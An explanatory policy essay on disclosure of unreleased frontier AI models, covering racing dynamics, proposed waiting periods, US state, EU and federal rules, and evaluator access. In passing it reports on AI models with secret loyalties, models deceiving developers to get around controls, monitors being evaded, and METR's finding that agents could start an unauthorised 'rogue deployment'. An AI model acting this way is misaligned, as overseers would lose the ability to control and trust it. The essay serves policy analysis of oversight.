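There is some evidence for the first part of this mechanism. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But a faster pace increases the company's lead only if rivals speed up less. Suppose the leader makes two years' worth of ordinary progress each year, and a rival with only public models makes one and a half. A lead worth three months of ordinary progress would grow to nine months' worth after a year. If both companies made two years' worth, the lead would stay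 at three months' worth.

The worst outcome would be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a technological or other advantage large enough for one project to dominate the world completely. Few leads come close. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years and did not gain control of the rest of the world. An AI lead could be different if the AI also improved itself and did work that otherwise takes millions of people, but a lead of a few months in mathematics or hacking is far from that.

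### People who can refuse

A group can take over a country without dominating the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse to help. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader would need the consent of far fewer people.

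Davidson and his co-authors also warn that insiders could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it appears to serve its users but actually serves one person. The model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helps train. Even without secret loyalties, a few people with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it for hacking, persuasion and planning.

AI can't replace soldiers until armed forces buy machines that fight without them, and legislators and suppliers would probably notice those purchases. Exclusive access to advanced AI could become dangerous before then. Announcing a model's abilities would help citizens and officials prepare for that danger, but it would not reveal whether the model was secretly loyal to someone. Independent experts would have to examine the model and how the company trained it to find that out.

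Automation would also remove people who might leak. At the higher of Grimes's two rates, cutting the number who know a secret from 5,000 to 50 would lower the chance of exposure within a year from about 71% to about 1%.

### Why disclosure might be dangerous

A company that announces a powerful model tells thieves what to look for, and it can't get the weights back once someone has copied them. Anthropic's own figures suggest the risk is serious. The company recently fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as The Straits Times reported, and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to make its weights harder to steal.

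Releasing the model online lets criminals use it, even though the company keeps the weights, and they can keep trying to get past its safeguards. If a safeguard blocked 99% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 200 times would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The company could ban the account before then, but the attacker could open others. A company that serves only a few vetted partners has far fewer users to monitor.

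Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the most careful argument about rivals. He thought openness would mostly benefit society in the short term by spreading useful technology. But near the arrival of very advanced AI, openness about source code and scientific results could make the race closer. For example, a company that leads by six months can spend four of them making its model safer and still finish first. If disclosure cuts the lead to three months, the company can't do all of that safety work and still finish first.

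Bostrom suspected that openness about capabilities might have the same effect, but he favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's goals. He added that the answer could depend on whose interests count. People alive today may gain from faster progress, because they could otherwise die before AI produces new medicines. Future generations have more reason to prefer caution, because they lose everything if the technology goes badly wrong.

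A mathematical model supports his worry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that competing teams could take greater risks if they knew one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners than a team that can't tell and has to weigh all the possibilities.

A lead gives a company room to be cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will be. In one example, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. That is his own assessment, and Anthropic used the model internally throughout.

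### Whether rivals would find out anyway

Kokotajlo once accepted the argument that announcing a lead would spur rivals, but he now thinks they are already going nearly as fast as they can and would hardly speed up. He also expects Chinese spies to learn what is happening whether or not the American public does, much as Soviet spies learned of the atomic bomb before most of Congress.

If he is right about the spies, secrecy mainly keeps information from the public. Suppose, to use an invented figure, there is an 80% chance that a rival government already knows about a capability. The expected harm from announcing it is then a fifth of what it would be if the rival certainly didn't know. But the history is mixed, since Germany and Japan never infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

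The reply supports announcing a capability more than releasing the model or publishing the method, because a spy who learns that a model exists may not be able to copy it. It also doesn't apply to criminals or small companies, which have no intelligence service. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he thinks executives and officials exaggerate this drawback.

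The main arguments therefore apply differently to the three kinds of disclosure:

| Concern | Announcing the capability | Releasing the model | Publishing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Attracts thieves | Lets rivals distil the model, even if the weights stay private | Makes theft less necessary |
| Misuse | Little direct effect | Gives criminals a tool, subject to safeguards | Helps anyone with enough chips to build an unguarded version |
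| Faster rivals | May make them hurry | Also gives them a tool for their research | Helps them most |
| Undetected errors | Lets outsiders ask questions | Lets outsiders test the model | Lets outsiders study how it acquired its goals |
| Concentrated power | Warns citizens and officials | Gives other people a similar tool | Helps mainly groups with enough chips |

Announcing the capability is usually the safest first step, because it warns the public without giving anyone the model. But it is also the least useful form of disclosure for outsiders who want to check a company's claims.

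### Amodei's waiting period

By late 2026, the argument had moved from whether companies should tell the public about their best models to what they should do with them first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

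The second essay instead proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety and security work could begin as soon as the company approved the model for internal use. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The waiting period does not require a company to tell the public anything. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists separate proposals that would, including one to require disclosure of serious incidents. He also notes that the company would have to assess a frontier model's risks when it started training or using the model, not just before release.

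Critics doubt that such short waits would achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers could continue with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. These numbers depend on one speculative model, but 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

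In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called for a halt instead. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days, even if all other capability research stopped during each wait.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and which makes models more capable. The same experiment can be safety research and also make models more capable.

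### Patel's amendment

In December the podcast host Patel (2026) proposed a stricter rule in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. The company could take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

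The rules would have led to very different waits for Mythos. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the waiting period had started then, the company's 14-day rule would have let it use the model to build a successor from 10 March, while Amodei's 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May. Patel's wait would have started only with the public release on 9 June and ended on 7 September, but his rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release the public version sooner.

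Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. Preparing a release takes staff away from research, and new models may become unpopular as they replace workers. A company may also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter. By the letter's estimate, Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. Even if the estimate is accurate, Anthropic's use could have grown for reasons other than secrecy.

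In his amendment, Patel also challenges the employees who suggested to Mills that companies could sell products for business, science and mathematics while keeping their most capable models internal. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it helps to build its successor. He compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous to take to the park.

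The comparison is persuasive for a model that might disobey its developers, but weaker for one that obeys too readily. Such a model could be fairly safe with a few trusted engineers but dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons. Patel answers that a company whose monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon can't trust them to catch rogue AI agents in its data centre either. But a monitor could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

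Ninety days of public use without problems would not prove that the model was safe. AdamYedidia supports the amendment but doubts this part of the argument. Public users would test the model on far more tasks than the company could, but they would not give it control over the training of its successor. A model that behaved well in public might still misbehave when given that control.

Patel's reply also has no force against employees who want companies to stop training stronger models altogether, since they would not use the dangerous model to build another one. The companies fear losing ground if they stop alone. In a separate essay, OpenAI's leaders asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

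### A model that finds flaws in most software

Suppose a company trains a model that can find serious flaws in most widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The software's makers would need time to fix the flaws, and criminals would pay for access to the model.

Keeping the model internal is the obvious choice for the first few weeks. The company could use it to find software flaws and report them privately to the software's makers, much as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. But if open-weight developers kept catching up at their recent pace, the lead would have only about even odds of lasting 90 days, even with secrecy. A company that told nobody would waste that time, because the makers would not know they had to hurry.

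Amodei's waiting period would allow these repairs, since it exempts security work. It would also keep developers from building an even better hacking model while the repairs were under way. However, it would not settle who should hear about the flaws or when the public should get the model.

Under Patel's amendment, the company could wait until the makers had fixed the worst flaws before releasing the model. Because its 90 days would start only at release, the company would have a good reason to help them quickly, but its managers might also declare the safeguards good enough too early. If the public version refused to look for flaws at all, the 90 days would reveal little about the internal version's most dangerous ability.

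A similar case arose on 2 December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three American government bodies, including the NSA, had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that the officials did not name the affected systems, but wanted organisations to strengthen their systems before such AI became widespread.

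This announcement gave operators a reason to act without showing attackers what to attack. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Other organisations had less information, and people started guessing. Business Today reported Elon Musk's suggestion that AI might have broken a common form of RSA.

The case also supports keeping a lead. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #197* that some discoveries of this kind could be terrifying if closed American models were not well ahead of the rest. Here the companies told the government, which could then warn others. If the same abilities had first appeared in a model anyone could download, criminals might have learned of the weaknesses at the same time as the people trying to fix them.

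Anthropic went further with another set of discoveries and published the method. Its models had helped find a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind two standards for quantum-resistant encryption. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the method beats older ones only for keys far longer than anyone uses. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers before publishing the papers, but did not release the models.

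Publication was fairly easy to justify because the method posed no practical threat and publishing it gave cryptographers time to look for related weaknesses. Anthropic would have had a harder choice if the attack had worked in practice. Even after the makers issue a fix, many users take months to install it, as the WannaCry attack showed. A company could therefore announce the danger at once but would have to keep the details private until most users were safe, and it might not know when that was.

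## Disclosure rules and outside access for unreleased AI models

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on what developers of advanced AI must report, and the White House has made two voluntary arrangements with the industry. The laws require developers to report less about a model they keep in-house than about one they sell.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone kill more than 50 people.

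Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for testing or developing the model. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing a report on it.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public can't request them under the state's public records law.

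An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if they have already caused serious harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would have to report that even if nobody was hurt and the model had only been used internally. The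 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secret government project inside an AI company, already one of the hardest kinds to detect, could therefore go unreported if the contract required secrecy.

### Protection for whistleblowers

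SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

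Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on the investigation. Directors and senior managers see the complaints each quarter, except for complaints about themselves.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write code might not qualify, although an older California law protects other employees who report violations. Legislators removed protection for contractors when they amended the bill. The new law does not protect anyone for talking to reporters, as Mills's sources did.

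The protections should make employees more willing to tell officials what they know. They may do little to inform the public, because employees' reports are also exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of these reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents.

### New York and the European Union

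New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which examined the laws as they stood in January 2026, found the act's provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. As in California, large developers must send confidential summaries of the risks every quarter, but in New York they go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

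New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's gives them 15 days. It also requires large developers to register and renew every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. But the law has no whistleblower protection, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. When the governor signed it, the planned penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

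The EU's AI Act relies more on private reports to regulators, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts with California's requirement to publish. A code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. Signatories must write a general safety framework and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. When they place one of the most capable models on the market, they must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on it, including its abilities and test results.

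It is unclear whether a company that only uses a model internally has to provide that detailed report. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI system a company builds around it. Its rules for systems cover a company's own use, but its rules for models refer to placing them on the market. However, the act's preamble suggests that a model should count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

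*Internal Deployment Gaps* concludes from this passage that the act would cover most models in serious internal use. But it also says that, for these models, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too. The act's limits on this point were still untested in January 2026.

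The EU has the largest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The federal order and the White House accord

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described it as giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower, because the access period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen long before public release.

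Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The NSA director decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled only at mathematics might not qualify. A company that never intended to share its model with anyone would also have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the final order does not set criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they had not published it. The public therefore knew that the government had a scheme for testing unreleased models, but not how it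 worked.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover unreleased models.

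The accord does little to inform outsiders. It has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), or by about the start of February 2027.

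| Rule | What outsiders receive about an internal model | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports, to a state office | Usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, to a New York office | Every quarter from 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
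| EU AI Act and code | A general framework and incident reports, perhaps a detailed model report | Incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Executive order | Federal access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None |
| White House accord | An auditor's access, with reports to the company's board | No fixed schedule | None |

### Why internal models can escape the rules

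Even where a law mentions internal use, a company may be able to argue that the law does not yet apply. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines that word. It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Researchers often test a model by giving it real work, so it may be unclear when testing ends and use begins.

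A model can also change after the company has assessed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps* gives the example of a model that a company assesses in January and retrains every day in February while connecting it to more of the company's tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria. Customers usually want a product to stay stable between versions, but a company's own researchers can change a model whenever they like and create several variants.

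Regulators' largest problem is that they may not know what to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps* illustrates this with a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. They cannot learn about a secret model from sales, customers' complaints or independent tests, which reveal a lot about public models. Even the victims of an internal model may not notice it. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 never detected the intrusions.

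California's quarterly summaries partly address this problem, because the company must send them without being asked. But officials receive only the summary, not the test results behind it, and the law gives them no independent way to check it. A summary can also be accurate but omit what matters, as the Swiss oversight committee's fact sheet on weakened cipher machines did.

*Internal Deployment Gaps* suggests basing the rules on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. A limit on the total computation a model uses would be easier to verify but might miss a dangerous model that used little computation. Another suggestion is to block a company from releasing models until its internal ones comply. That would put pressure on a company that needs customers, but much less on one that has decided to keep its best model to itself.

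### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes its AI research or the systems it uses to build and run its models. They define unreleased models separately, and a model can be both unreleased and internally deployed.

OpenAI's mathematics model was unreleased in the autumn of 2026, but it would not have been internally deployed in this sense if staff had used it only to prove theorems. Charnock and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because companies are very likely to use their best models for their own research.

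For an internally deployed model, outsiders mainly need to know how much freedom it has and who checks its work, whether or not it is also on sale. If a model is unreleased, outsiders also can't easily judge its abilities or how much damage thieves could do with it.

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would give priority to four questions that they think companies could answer at little cost:

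- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

They recommend reporting every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. The reports would not depend on product launches, so they would also cover work that never leads to a product. Companies would publish a general account and send sensitive details privately to regulators or independent evaluators.

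Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not fully check these reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose a false claim. This argument is weaker when a company expects to keep both the model and its test results secret, because outsiders are then less likely to see the evidence. In California, a false statement would also cost the company at most $1 million.

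### METR's access to internal models

Independent evaluators can check some of what a company writes about itself. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also let METR read the models' unedited reasoning and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered each company as a whole between 16 February and 16 March and was not tied to a product release.

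METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could include in a public report, but they could not veto that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments. METR considered this more independence than evaluators had been given before.

METR also acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. The companies could remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said it also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its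 assessment. It explained that it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses.

The arrangement still let METR reach a conclusion that no outsider could have reached from public models. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change quickly as models improved, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

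One METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing how well the company monitored its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the arrangement as part of the evidence for its risk assessment, though an Anthropic employee had initiated it separately.

In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. Amodei made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could follow a model as it changes, which a quarterly report can't do. How much the public learns from them will depend on what they are allowed to publish and whether a company can dismiss them without explanation.

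### What the rules would have revealed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Only some of these rules and schemes existed then, but those weeks can be used to examine what difference each would have made.

SB 53 was already in force and required Anthropic to publish a report by 7 April, the day it gave the model to its partners. Anthropic published one that day. Before then, the state might have received a confidential summary. If a company files every 91 days, on dates unrelated to its model launches, there is about a 46% chance that a filing falls within the 42 days between staff getting the model and partners getting it. A filing at the end of March would have come 35 days after staff got the model, but one on 25 February might have been too early to include an assessment of it. New York's law would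 have worked in much the same way, except that officials would also have had Anthropic's name in a register.

The EU's AI Office would have had Anthropic's general safety framework. It would have received a detailed report on the model only if Anthropic's internal use had counted as placing the model on the market, and probably only if some of that use had taken place in the EU.

Under the later executive order, federal agencies could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before its release to partners and 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. Under the 90 days in the earlier drafts, the government's access period would have begun on 7 January, before staff had the model. Anthropic let government bodies test the model before the announcement without any such order.

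METR's assessment overlapped with the first three weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic gave METR its strongest model during that time, METR could have tested Mythos Preview well before the public heard of it. But METR would have needed Anthropic's approval to publish private information about the model, and its public report did not appear until 19 May.

| Rule or scheme | The public before 7 April | Government | Outside evaluator |
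|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing about the model | Perhaps a confidential summary | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, if in force | Nothing about the model | Perhaps a confidential summary | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | Nothing about the model | A general framework, perhaps a detailed report | Nothing |
| Executive order, if in force | Nothing | Access from 8 March at the earliest | Nothing |
| White House accord, if in force | Nothing | Nothing | Access to check the company's controls |
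| METR's pilot | Nothing | Nothing | Access to the strongest internal model |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | A general account of the new abilities, perhaps after a delay | More detail | More detail, in confidence |

The public might have learned something before the announcement only under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues. They say a company should disclose, for example, a jump in a model's cyberattack ability, and a change that large should have triggered a report before the 90 days were up. An early report may not have been wise, though, since it could have alerted criminals before Anthropic's partners had started to fix their software.

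### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies have good reasons to worry about disclosure. A report on how much computing power they devote to internal research could reveal their strategy and push rivals to copy it. Details of their monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Regulators might also leak what they receive, lose it to hackers or have to release it under a public records law.

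SB 53 deals with some of these worries by restricting who can read the summaries and exempting them from records requests. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

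Showing a report to officials should add little to the risk of a leak. If 5,000 employees already know about a model, telling 50 officials increases the number of people who could leak it by 1%. Theft is a more serious concern, because one government office could hold reports from every leading company. A short summary would be less useful to a thief than full test results, but also less useful to the regulator.

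Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to publish useful information without exposing the most sensitive details. A company could report how much faster its models are improving without saying how many chips it uses. Anthropic did something similar when it reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. A company could also share information that is only temporarily sensitive, such as how an internal model relates to its public ones, with regulators immediately and with the public after a short delay.

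Confidentiality can make companies more open with evaluators. Pressure to publish can discourage that openness, and a company that has to publicly reveal every problem it finds may not look as hard for problems. But if the reports always stay confidential, the public has to trust officials to understand them and act on them. Publishing the reports after a fixed delay would leave the public less dependent on officials, provided that the company could not keep extending the delay.
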